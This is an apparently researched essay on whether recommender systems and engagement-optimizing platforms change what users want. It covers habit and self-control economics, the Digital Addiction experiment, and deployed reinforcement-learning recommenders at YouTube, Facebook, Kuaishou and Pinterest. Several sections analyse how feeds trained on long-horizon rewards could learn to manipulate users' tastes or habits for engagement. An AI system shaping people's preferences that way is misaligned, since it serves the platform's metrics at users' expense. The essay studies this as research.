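In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Someone with adaptive preferences may be satisfied, but this is weak evidence that they are well off, because the satisfaction came from wanting less.

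Recommenders control much of what their users see, so a natural worry is that they could change what users want by limiting what they show. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, users drifted toward tastes that they expected future recommendations to satisfy. A feed could therefore raise engagement by narrowing its recommendations and waiting for users to stop wanting the rest. This could happen without any error in the users' reasoning and without the feed concealing anything.

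The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in a 2009 paper, arguing that it can be rational to act on them. An ageing runner who loses interest in racing and comes to love coaching has adapted to her limits, but it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really enjoy coaching.

The defence is weaker for a feed, because a platform sets many of the limits itself. The runner can't get her speed back, but the feed could have kept showing the items its users stopped wanting. A platform could offer those items again to find out whether users would still have chosen them.

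## How do economists model habit and self-control on engagement platforms?

Economists have mostly studied a simpler change than Bob's conversion, called habit formation, in which people who use something a lot often come to want more of it. They also study self-control problems, in which people use more of something than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. Economists usually define addiction as a combination of the two. A self-control problem resembles a clash between first- and second-order desires, but experimenters can measure it in minutes and dollars.

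### A stock of past use

The standard model of habit comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. A person divides their money between an ordinary good, $y$, and a potentially addictive one, $c$. Their enjoyment also depends on a stock, $S$, which sums up how much of $c$ they have consumed in the past:

$$u = u(y, c, S), \qquad \dot S = c - \delta S$$

Here $\dot S$ is the rate at which the stock changes. Present consumption adds to the stock, and the effects of past consumption wear off at the rate $\delta$. The full model also lets people spend money on changing the stock directly. The person plans consumption over a lifetime, discounting the future at the rate $\sigma$. For a harmful good, they treat the price as the shop price plus the value of the later damage from today's consumption.

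Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more of it later. For that, the stock has to increase the desire for another unit, but this isn't enough, because a bigger stock may also make further consumption more damaging. Near a steady level of consumption, the condition is

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

where $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much the stock increases the desire for another unit, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how fast the harm from the stock mounts up. Suppose $\alpha_{cS}$ is 1, $-\alpha_{SS}$ is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.2. The left-hand side is 0.45 for a patient person with $\sigma = 0.05$, who won't get hooked, and 0.9 for an impatient one with $\sigma = 0.5$, who may. So whether a good is addictive depends on the person as well as the good.

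When the effect is strong enough, the steady level becomes unstable. Someone slightly above it consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it gradually stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why people tend to quit strong addictions abruptly.

The two-item feed fits this model. Each showing of B adds to a stock that never wears off, and the stock raises the chance of a click. Carroll and colleagues would say that the user's preferences have changed, because the same item now gets a different response. Becker and Murphy would say that they haven't, because the function $u$ is the same and only the stock $S$ has grown. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it affects how one judges the result. If preferences are stable and people foresee the consequences, an addict has chosen the addiction. Jon Elster has objected that this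 doesn't fit the many addicts who are ambivalent and want more control over themselves.

### Present bias and not knowing about it

Later models add a conflict between what people plan and what they do. In the most common model of present bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, people multiply the value of everything in the future by a factor $\beta$ that is less than 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6, and staying up for an extra hour of videos gives someone a benefit of 5 at the time and a harm of 7 from tiredness the next day. A day in advance, both are in the future, so the person weighs 3 against 4.2 and plans an early night. At bedtime, the videos count for the full 5 and the tiredness still counts for only 4.2, so the person stays up.

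Someone who foresees this would pay for a lock on the app, but someone naive, who expects to follow the plan, sees no reason to. Partial awareness may not be enough. A person who believes their $\beta$ is 0.8 expects to compare 5 with 5.6 at bedtime and follow the plan, so they also go without the lock.

Habit makes this worse. Suppose the videos are worth 5 and the tiredness is a loss of 9, which present bias reduces to 5.4. The person goes to bed on time. But if one late night makes the next night's videos worth 5.5, and the person doesn't consider how tonight affects later nights, a single lapse leads to a late night every night. Without present bias, the person would compare 5.5 with 9 and go to bed on time.

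### Paying people to put their phones down

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for both forces in a randomized experiment. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start. (They often call this "social media use", though it includes all web browsing on the phone.)

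In "Digital Addiction" (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered a random quarter of their participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks, up to $150. They announced this bonus three weeks in advance, and it reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This lasting reduction is the evidence for habit formation.

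People who planned ahead as Becker and Murphy suppose would have cut down before the bonus began, because a smaller habit would make the money easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues calculate that such people would have reduced their use by about 16 minutes a day. The bonus group reduced its use by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, even though participants knew about the habit and, when asked, correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect.

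To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise it in a moment of temptation. Most could still extend their time on the day, though many had to wait first. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% set one at some point that was tight enough to bind, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

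About half of the time saved by the limits went to other phone apps, on which people had been less likely to set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps, and Allcott and colleagues don't know why the two results differ.

Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This suggests they were slightly naive about their self-control.

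### From 24 minutes to 48

The best-known number from this research is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment didn't observe this directly. Allcott and colleagues derived it from a model in which $x_t$ is daily use in hours during a three-week period, and the habit stock, $s_t$, follows

$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

In the simplest version, which fits the data almost as well as the full one, people ignore the future and use the apps for

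$$x_t = \frac{\zeta s_t + \xi - p_t + \gamma}{-\eta}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the strength of the habit, $\xi$ is the basic appeal of the apps, $p_t$ is the price of an hour, and $\gamma$ is temptation, the extra value an hour seems to have at the moment of choice. The parameter $\eta$, which is negative, measures how strongly people respond to price. The estimate takes four steps.

1. The bonus acted as a price of $2.50 an hour and reduced use by 0.93 hours a day, so $\eta$ is −2.50/0.93, or about −2.68.
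2. The way the effect faded, from 56 minutes to 19 to 12, gives $\rho \approx 0.30$ and $\zeta \approx 3.08$. Together these mean that an extra minute of daily use in one period adds about a third of a minute in the next.
3. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If they removed all temptation, then $\gamma$ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour.
4. In the long run, the habit stock settles at a level that depends on use itself. Removing temptation then reduces use by $\gamma / \left(-\eta - \zeta\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$, which is 1.09/1.37, or 0.8 hours. That is 48 minutes, or 31% of 153.

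Habit doubles the effect of temptation, from 24 minutes to 48, because people who use less now want less later and reduce their use further.

This doubling is the weakest part of the estimate. According to the model, the effect of the limits should grow from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 42 in the next three periods. In the experiment it shrank slightly, reaching 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to prices and to self-control tools, or that people's motivation to use the limits faded fast enough to hide the weakening of the habit. Without the doubling, the estimate would be close to the 16% the limits achieved.

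Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The limits can't have removed all temptation, since people could often extend them. If the limits people chose had been applied strictly to everyone's original use, they would have cut that use by 53 minutes a day across all their apps. Other ways of estimating $\gamma$ give values between about $1 and $3 an hour. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population also raises the estimate.

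The direction of some other biases is unclear. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits, and they expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without that guidance. The model assumes that demand is linear and that the habit decays at a constant rate. It also leaves out the effect of one person's use on their friends' use, which could make the total effect larger.

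In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) return to the experiment. They stand by the figure of about a third but stress how much people differ. They estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that short-form video has grown dramatically since 2020. The results were similar for participants under 30, but the study included nobody under 18, the group that concerns policymakers most.

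### Platforms that choose how addictive to be

A habit can form without anyone intending it, and the six apps included web browsers. Whether a platform gains by making its service more habit-forming is a separate question.

In *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), each platform first chooses a level of addictiveness, $d$. A consumer sees these levels, decides which platforms to join, and divides a limited amount of attention among them. The services are free, and a platform earns more when it gets more attention. A higher $d$ makes a service less worth joining but makes each extra minute more valuable to someone who has joined.

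Ichihashi and Kim show how habit could produce this combination. After a first period of use, the consumer measures later use against a reference point that rises with $d$. As with tolerance to a drug, they get less out of the same number of minutes and have more reason to add another. The consumer's far-sighted self decides which platforms to join, and their short-sighted self decides how long to stay.

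In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a consumer who spends $a$ units of attention on a platform gets a value of $1 - e^{-(a-d)}$ and gives up 0.5 in other things for each unit.

| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness chosen | Consumer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.0 | Two | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When attention is scarce, a single platform already gets all of it and has no reason to degrade its service to make it more addictive. Two platforms compete for the consumer's time, so each becomes more addictive, up to the point where the consumer would drop one of them. This leaves the consumer worse off than with one platform. When more attention is available, a single platform raises its addictiveness until the consumer barely gains from joining. Competition then helps, because the consumer can leave for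 the rival.

A legal cap on total screen time can make a single platform's service less addictive by removing the extra time it could gain. With several platforms, a cap can reduce addictiveness but can't eliminate it, because they still compete for the remaining time. In the model, consumers don't adopt such caps on their own, because one person's cap doesn't change how platforms design their services. If making a service addictive costs money, platforms may profit from agreeing on a limit.

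Platforms that charge a fixed price instead of selling attention don't make their services addictive. But consumers don't necessarily gain, because they have to pay. When there are at least two platforms and people have a fixed amount of time to spend on them, people are better off with free, addictive services than with paid ones.

These results depend on the consumer understanding in advance how each service will affect them. A single platform holds back only because it could otherwise lose that consumer. People who underestimate their own use, as the participants did, would join services that better-informed people would refuse, which presumably leaves platforms freer to raise $d$. The results also require that addictive features make a service worse. If a feature makes a service both better and harder to put down, competition improves quality.

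### When pleasing people pays

A platform can also bring people back by satisfying them. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, study an app that chooses between content that earns money now and content that keeps users happy. A user on the app stays for the next step with probability $f$, which rises with their satisfaction so far. A user who has left returns with the lower probability $(1-c)f$, where $c$ measures the friction of coming back.

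Suppose an app must permanently choose one type of content. Lucrative content earns 1 per visit and gives $f = 0.5$, while pleasing content earns 0.6 and gives $f = 0.8$. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Friction | Content | Discounted visits | Discounted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($c = 0$) | Lucrative | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| None ($c = 0$) | Pleasing | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Returning is half as likely ($c = 0.5$) | Lucrative | 4.2 | 4.2 |
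| Returning is half as likely ($c = 0.5$) | Pleasing | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Without friction, the app shows lucrative content and gets 5.5 visits. With friction, losing a user costs more, so the app switches to pleasing content and gets 7.2 visits but earns less. Calvano and colleagues also find in their general model that friction reduces revenue but can increase use.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that friction may come from a more addictive competitor, because users who switch to it are less likely to return. If so, an addictive rival could push an app to treat its own users better, whereas in Ichihashi and Kim's model the threat of losing attention to a rival can make every service worse. The results differ largely because Calvano and colleagues' app keeps people by pleasing them and cannot make them stay longer while enjoying it less, as platforms in Ichihashi and Kim's model can.

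A platform that looks only at return visits can't tell which of these it is doing.

### More of the app, or different things in it

The habit stock in these studies measures time spent watching, regardless of topic. Suppose someone watches 60 minutes of video a day, 80% of it sport and 20% politics. If a year later they watch 90 minutes in the same proportions, their habit has grown but their tastes haven't shifted between topics. If they instead watch 60 minutes but 80% of it is now politics, their habit stock is unchanged. The recommender simulations study only this second kind of change, a shift in preferences from one topic to another.

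Those simulations mostly can't show habit, because every user gets a fixed number of recommendations and can't spend longer on the platform. Phone Dashboard recorded which app people had open but not what they looked at, so "Digital Addiction" provides evidence that use builds a desire for more use, but no evidence about whether feeds change what people like to see.

A platform may change people's tastes and build habit at the same time. If short videos are more habit-forming than articles, a feed that moves people from articles to videos changes both their tastes and the time they spend. But a platform can also build habit without changing tastes, for example with notifications or autoplay.

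Repeating the bonus experiment while recording what people watch would help to separate a general habit of using the app from tastes that the feed sustains. If people wanted the same mix of content in smaller amounts after three weeks of reduced use, that would suggest a general habit. If they had lost interest in some topics but not others, the feed had probably been sustaining the interests they lost.

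### Does heavy use show that people value it?

Many people who spend hours on an app may simply like it. Becker and Murphy count music, religion and jogging among the things people can become addicted to, and in their model an addiction can be beneficial. Allcott and colleagues accept that habit formation can reflect learning, or investment in friendships that make an app more useful. In their sample, 42% of people said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 brief cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

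The best evidence against treating all use as valuable is that people will give up money for a tool that limits it, which someone happy with their use would have no reason to do. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers, but that would hardly explain why most kept their limits for twelve weeks, or why demand for limits was higher among people who scored higher on survey measures of addiction. Many of the minutes also weren't worth much to people, since they gave up 39% of their use for a bonus of $2.50 an hour.

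But if the marginal minutes are worth little, losing them to temptation does little damage. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at about 22 cents a day per person, or $4.62 over three weeks. In the brief, they put the total at about $20 billion a year for American users, well below the low end of the value estimates for a single platform. People can overuse a product and still be much better off for having it. The calculation leaves out any direct effect of accumulated use on well-being, such as lost peace of mind, which the experiment was too short to measure.

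The effects on self-reported well-being were also small. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people reported concentrating better. The effect of the limits was about half as large and not statistically significant, and neither treatment significantly affected happiness or depression. A later study, which the brief describes, had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram for five weeks and found that a related index improved by about 0.05 standard deviations.

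In research by Bursztyn and colleagues, users reported that social media platforms benefited them, but the overall effect turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Some users would have preferred that the platform not exist, but stayed because they feared missing out. Even if these users had no bad habits and perfect self-control, their heavy use would be a poor measure of how much they valued the platform.

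Kleinberg and colleagues think it is equally wrong to ignore the addictive appeal of online content and to assume that all of it is addictive. Allcott and colleagues propose classifying a feature as addictive if people use it but would choose in advance not to have it, and as merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. The distinction already matters in court, where in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. But Allcott and colleagues say more research is needed on which features are addictive and which are merely engaging.

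They are also studying, with two other economists, how long temptation lasts. In the original experiment, participants with limits were randomly assigned to wait zero, two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend their time, or were not allowed to extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, someone who still wants to go on after waiting two minutes is probably making a choice they would have endorsed beforehand.

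## Are deployed recommenders trained in ways that reward shifting users?

Some deployed recommenders are trained in ways that reward shifting users. A recommender can learn to build a habit or change a taste for later gain only if its training links a recommendation to what the user does afterwards. Engineers at several large platforms have described systems that make this link, over periods from a few hours to many visits. But those systems mostly work alongside models that predict only the user's next response, and none of the engineers' papers tests whether a lasting change in users' tastes produced the reported gains.

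### Most models predict the next response

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), by researchers at Google, YouTube and the University of Texas, reported that most practical recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored the long-term effects of recommendations on users. That still describes much of the industry. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), by Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company AI VK, reports that the models that pick candidates from a large catalogue typically learn to predict the next item a user will interact with. According to the same paper, reinforcement learning doesn't always mean optimizing for the long term, and two recent systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to make a model agree with the platform's ranker, which does not optimize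 long-term reward.

Cost is one reason the move to reinforcement learning has been slow. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to convert existing systems, calls the move "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". Its method starts from the production model and, for safety, keeps the new policy close to it. A learner under that constraint would probably struggle to find a strategy very different from anything the old system did.

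A model that predicts one response at a time can still favour later engagement if that response unfolds over time. According to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, YouTube moved from click rates to watch time and session length as its main targets around 2011–2012. They explain the change by saying that click rates rewarded misleading thumbnails and that watch time converts more directly into advertising, and both explanations may be true. Session length depends on several recommendations in a row, so a system scored on it is rewarded for recommending videos that leave people wanting another.

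### Systems that count later behaviour

Four papers describe deployed systems in enough detail to check what they were rewarded for. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model, and *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's notifications. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) covers the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) covers Pinterest.

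| System | What earns reward | How far ahead it counts | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, one of many models that propose videos | User activity after a click | 4 to 10 hours | Logs from several recommenders, under a day old |
| Facebook, push notifications | Interactions and activity on Facebook, less a cost for each notification | Not stated | Logs from the old system, then daily logs from the new one |
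| Kuaishou, the weights used to rank videos | Coming back sooner, plus watch time and interactions | Many visits, each counting 5% less than the one before | Logged sessions |
| Pinterest, home feed and other surfaces | Immediate engagement, plus later saves, downloads and screenshots | The rest of the session | Logged sessions |

All four count a user's later behaviour toward an earlier recommendation. They also learn from logged data rather than by experimenting freely on users, which affects what they can discover.

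Chen and colleagues' YouTube model learns from logs produced mostly by other recommenders. They correct for this by giving more weight to recommendations that the new model would make more often than the old systems did. To keep the estimates stable, they apply the correction only to the current recommendation, so the later rewards still come from videos the old systems chose.

In the two-item feed, this makes it harder to learn that showing B leads to more clicks over time. Suppose the old feed showed B half the time. Showing B once loses 0.2 of a click and adds 0.1 to the click rate on each later B, so the gain makes up for the loss after four more items. If the old feed showed B only 5% of the time, that takes 40 more items, although a feed that always showed B would have more clicks in total within six. Repeated retraining could still move the feed toward B in steps, because a new model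 that shows B slightly more often produces logs in which B looks slightly better. Matveev and colleagues keep several of the later correction factors, which should make multi-step strategies easier to find. They tested this on a public music dataset, not on live users.

YouTube's window of 4 to 10 hours is long enough to credit a video for starting an evening of viewing, but too short to credit it for a taste that takes weeks to develop. Chen and colleagues say their goal is long-term satisfaction, but they measure it by viewing. When one change left viewing time flat and raised the number of videos watched by 0.53%, they took this as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. The next change raised viewing time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%, and they counted that as an improvement too.

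Facebook's earlier notification system predicted whether someone would click. Gauci and colleagues replaced it because it missed the long-term value of sending a notification. Their system estimates the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, and sends it if the reward from sending is higher by a large enough margin. One version, for people who run Facebook pages, is trained on data spanning several weeks so that it can identify administrators who will stay active with the help of notifications.

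Before training, Gauci and colleagues' software checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. One requirement is that some feature of the state both depends on the system's actions and predicts reward. If no feature does, the problem fails the check, because a simpler method that ignores the future would be enough. This requirement is close to the instrumental control incentive in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagrams, but Facebook's engineers looked for it as a sign that reinforcement learning would help. The feature could be something other than users' tastes, such as the number of notifications someone has already received that day.

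Kuaishou's reward extends furthest into the future of the four. Cai and colleagues score their system on the time between a user's visits, and a visit 14 visits from now counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app twice a day, that is a week ahead. However, the system influences which videos are shown only by setting eight weights for each request, which determine how much the ranking depends on predicted watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on. It could learn that favouring videos likely to win a follow brings a certain kind of user back sooner, but it has no weight for promoting one topic over another.

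In a test on randomly chosen users, Cai and colleagues compared it with a standard method of tuning the same weights. The gap in how often people opened the app grew for about 100 days and settled at 0.45%, and the number of daily users rose by 0.2%. They attribute the growth to continued training. Users might also have been forming a habit, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because the groups were still seeing different feeds.

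*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou system that aims more directly at attachment, using reinforcement learning on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024, Kuaishou tried it on the short-video feed for 20% of users. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the researchers credit to stronger relationships between users and creators. If they are right, the system raised engagement partly by changing what people wanted to watch, much like Kasirzadeh and Evans's example of a feed that creates new fans for a singer. But the system could have produced the same figures by finding creators whom viewers already liked.

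### Rewarding the signs of a heavier user

Pinterest's engineers chose their reward by looking at how users change. Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after the day under study. The researchers trained a model to predict these transitions from what people did on that day. Saving images, following chains of related images and engaging deeply with varied content predicted a transition, while light browsing mostly didn't once they adjusted for how much each person had seen. They then trained the recommender to favour items that lead to some of the predictive behaviours.

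Pinterest rewards its recommender for producing signs that usually come before someone becomes a heavier user, but producing those signs may not make anyone a heavier user. Someone who has just started planning a wedding will save a lot of images and come back often, whatever the feed shows them. The model's predictions were also only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a heavier user and one who didn't, it would correctly pick the one who did about 65–70% of the time.

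Wang and colleagues present their method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they consider hard to deploy. Their model learns by ordinary prediction, but its prediction target includes engagement later in the session. If showing someone B makes them click on more B items in the next half hour, the training label for B goes up. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore doesn't remove the incentive to shift users, although the short window limits it.

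One of Pinterest's rewards is explicitly for engagement with new interests. If a user engages with an item that is far enough from all of their established interests, that example counts double in training. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases" (roughly, reasons for using Pinterest) rose by 0.18%. The engineers built the goal of broadening users' interests into the reward, so the system did not need to find that strategy by itself. Some users who engaged with new interests may already have had them but never seen a matching item.

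### The slower loop around the model

Even when a model predicts only the next click, the company decides which model to keep based on longer-term results. Engineers run A/B tests, in which they give a new version to a random group of users, compare it with the current one and launch it if the results are good. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a set of slides by Collis on a long-running advertising experiment, notes that platforms like Facebook run thousands of these tests every day. The platforms also keep a holdout group that gets none of the changes, to measure their cumulative effect over a longer period.

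At Pinterest, such a loop led a team to revise a change that had improved short-term results. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for images that people opened and closed again within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were engaging less and coming back less. The team lowered the threshold for those users to half a second, tested again for a month, and kept the new version after retention trends turned positive for both groups.

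This setup resembles the population-based training that led Krueger and colleagues' short-sighted learners to pursue later rewards. The inner loop fits immediate responses, and the outer loop keeps whichever version does best after its effects on users have had time to show up. A version of a feed that increased its test users' interest in what the platform has plenty of would score well for that reason. This is an inference from the structure of the two loops. None of the platforms' papers reports a test of whether the winning versions change users more.

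Several differences from Krueger and colleagues' tests suggest a weaker effect. Pinterest's home feed tests run for three or four weeks, so changes in users can help a version win only if they improve its results within that time, unless the company also checks a holdout group. Engineers propose each version for a reason, whereas population-based training makes random changes. The model in a test also learns mostly from people who aren't using it. Chen and colleagues note that their test groups are so small that almost all the feedback comes from users of the current system.

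Some of the tuning is closer to the original, though. Kuaishou's older method for setting its ranking weights, the cross-entropy method, tries many settings, keeps the best and draws new ones near them. Wang and colleagues also use an automatic search to set the weights that combine their model's predictions. If the score in such a search includes return visits, the search can favour settings that change users even if no engineer intends it.

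### How Google measured a change in its users

An ordinary A/B test mixes how people respond to a new feature with how months of using it have changed them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google's search advertising group separated the two. They wanted to know whether the ads people had seen changed how likely they were to click on later ads. They call a decline "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

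Their first design adds a final stage to the test. After one group has had the new treatment for months and the other has had the old one, both get the same treatment. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what the groups saw earlier. This design gives no answer until the treatment is over, so they added a second:

1. One group of users gets the new treatment every day for months.
2. A second group gets the new treatment too, but the researchers draw it afresh each day from people who otherwise get the old one.
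3. On any given day, both groups see the same thing, so a difference in their clicks measures how much the longer exposure has changed the first group.

Across ten changes to the number of ads and the way Google ranked them, users' average willingness to click moved gradually to a new level and stayed there. This nearly matches the formal models' definition of a preference shift, which is a different response to the same slate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces both ads blindness (less willingness to click) and sightedness (more willingness) to how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages behind them were.

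In 2011 Google acted on the results by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In a short test, more ads would have seemed to bring in more money, but people shown too many poor ads learned to ignore them.

Hohnhold and colleagues also built a model that predicts long-term change from short-term measurements, and used it to set objectives for the ads system. Google therefore deliberately used a score that rewarded making people more willing to click on ads. Because people's behaviour changed in response to ad quality, this score favoured fewer, better ads, which most people would probably welcome. The same kind of score would favour a less welcome method if that method raised later clicks as reliably.

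The measurements follow browser cookies rather than people, and they describe the average user. They concern clicks on search ads, so they are not evidence about tastes in videos or news. Hohnhold and colleagues also found it much harder to model the effects of page design changes than those of ad quality. Still, the study shows that a company can measure how its product changes the way people respond, and may find this worth doing.

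### What outsiders would need to see

Gamba and colleagues note that platforms give outsiders no access to their ranking models or to the logic that selects candidates. Published papers reveal some of this information, but companies choose what to publish, and a paper about one component rarely describes the whole feed. Court cases, such as the one that ended in a verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026, can force companies to release records they otherwise wouldn't.

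Public data allows a partial test. Cai and colleagues used *KuaiRand*, the log that includes randomly chosen videos, to build simulated users who can leave the app and come back up to ten days later. With a basic version of their learner, simulated users returned slightly sooner when the discount factor was 0.9 (after 1.96 days on average) than when it was zero (2.00 days). This comparison varies the learner's horizon while holding the users fixed, as a test for a learned strategy should. But the researchers reported only return times and next-day retention, not whether the simulated users' tastes changed.

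A live experiment would train the same recommender twice, once with a long horizon and once with a short one, and randomly assign users to each. After some months, both groups would get an identical feed, as in Google's design. If the long-horizon group then engaged more with the same videos, the longer horizon would have changed users in a way that benefits the platform. Kuaishou may already have part of the data. Cai and colleagues report that a discount factor of 0.95 worked better than other values in their system, so they presumably tried several.

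That comparison still wouldn't show that the recommender chose its videos *because* they changed people. A long-horizon system might change users more just by serving them better. To rule that out, researchers would also need to run the frozen-tastes test on simulated users.

Logs could provide more direct evidence if they included the items the system passed over and its predictions for each. A feed that changes users' tastes to raise later engagement should at first show them items with a lower predicted click rate than others it had available, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner did with opposing political posts. Feeds also do this to learn about their users, and Chen and colleagues add some randomness for that reason. Such exploration should taper off once the system can predict what someone likes, but a feed that is changing users' tastes should keep choosing the items that raise later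 engagement, even for users whose tastes it already predicts well.

To study the slower loop, researchers could use the results of past A/B tests, including results for versions the company rejected. They could compare versions that earned the same engagement in the first few days and check whether the ones that later won had changed their users more. This would require showing both groups the same feed for a period after each test. Companies may be reluctant to add that period, since each of Google's long-term studies took about three months.

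## What have experiments on real users found about feeds changing preferences?

Experiments on real users have found that recommenders can shift the ratings people give, the accounts they follow and, on X, some of their political views. Most of these shifts are small, and several of the largest experiments detected no change in attitudes. It is also hard to tell whether a user has changed or the system has only learned more about them.

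### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some recommenders show a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, before asking users for their own. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether the prediction pulls people's ratings toward it (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). An earlier version of the paper, with detailed results, is in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011).

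In one experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some first saw an invented prediction of their rating that supposedly came from a recommender. The average rating was 3.48 among people shown a prediction of 4.5, 2.78 among those shown 1.5, and 3.22 among those shown no prediction. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between the high-prediction and low-prediction groups shrank from 0.70 points to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

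Another group saw the prediction only after watching, and it shifted their ratings about as much (3.43 against 2.88). A prediction shown afterward can't have changed how much anyone enjoyed the show, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that it acts when people are working out what rating to give. This is weak evidence of a preference shift as the formal models define it, since the study didn't measure whether people who gave higher ratings were more likely to watch another episode.

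Two further experiments used a working recommender and raised or lowered its predictions. In one, among 197 people watching TV shows, those whose prediction was 1.5 points too high gave ratings about half a point above those whose prediction was 1.5 points too low. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and each point of distortion moved their ratings by 0.35 points on average.

Designers train the system on these ratings and also use them to check its accuracy. If the system overestimates how much someone will like a joke by one point, the person's rating moves 0.35 points toward the mistake. The measured error is then only 0.65 points, so the system looks about a third more accurate than it is. This is auto-induced distributional shift, even though nothing in the system plans to influence anyone.

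Bockstedt says in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020) that the bias is particularly pronounced when the system shows a specific number, such as a percentage or a mark out of ten. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) tested alternative displays.

Recommendations can also change people's choices by giving them information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment that randomized which films a recommender promoted and asked users what they believed about films. It concludes that much of a recommender's influence comes from the information it gives. Someone may watch a film because a recommendation convinced them they would like it, without any change in their taste in films.

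### Feeds and political attitudes

The largest experiments on feeds come from a collaboration between academics and Meta around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe one of them in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that listed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But over three months their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

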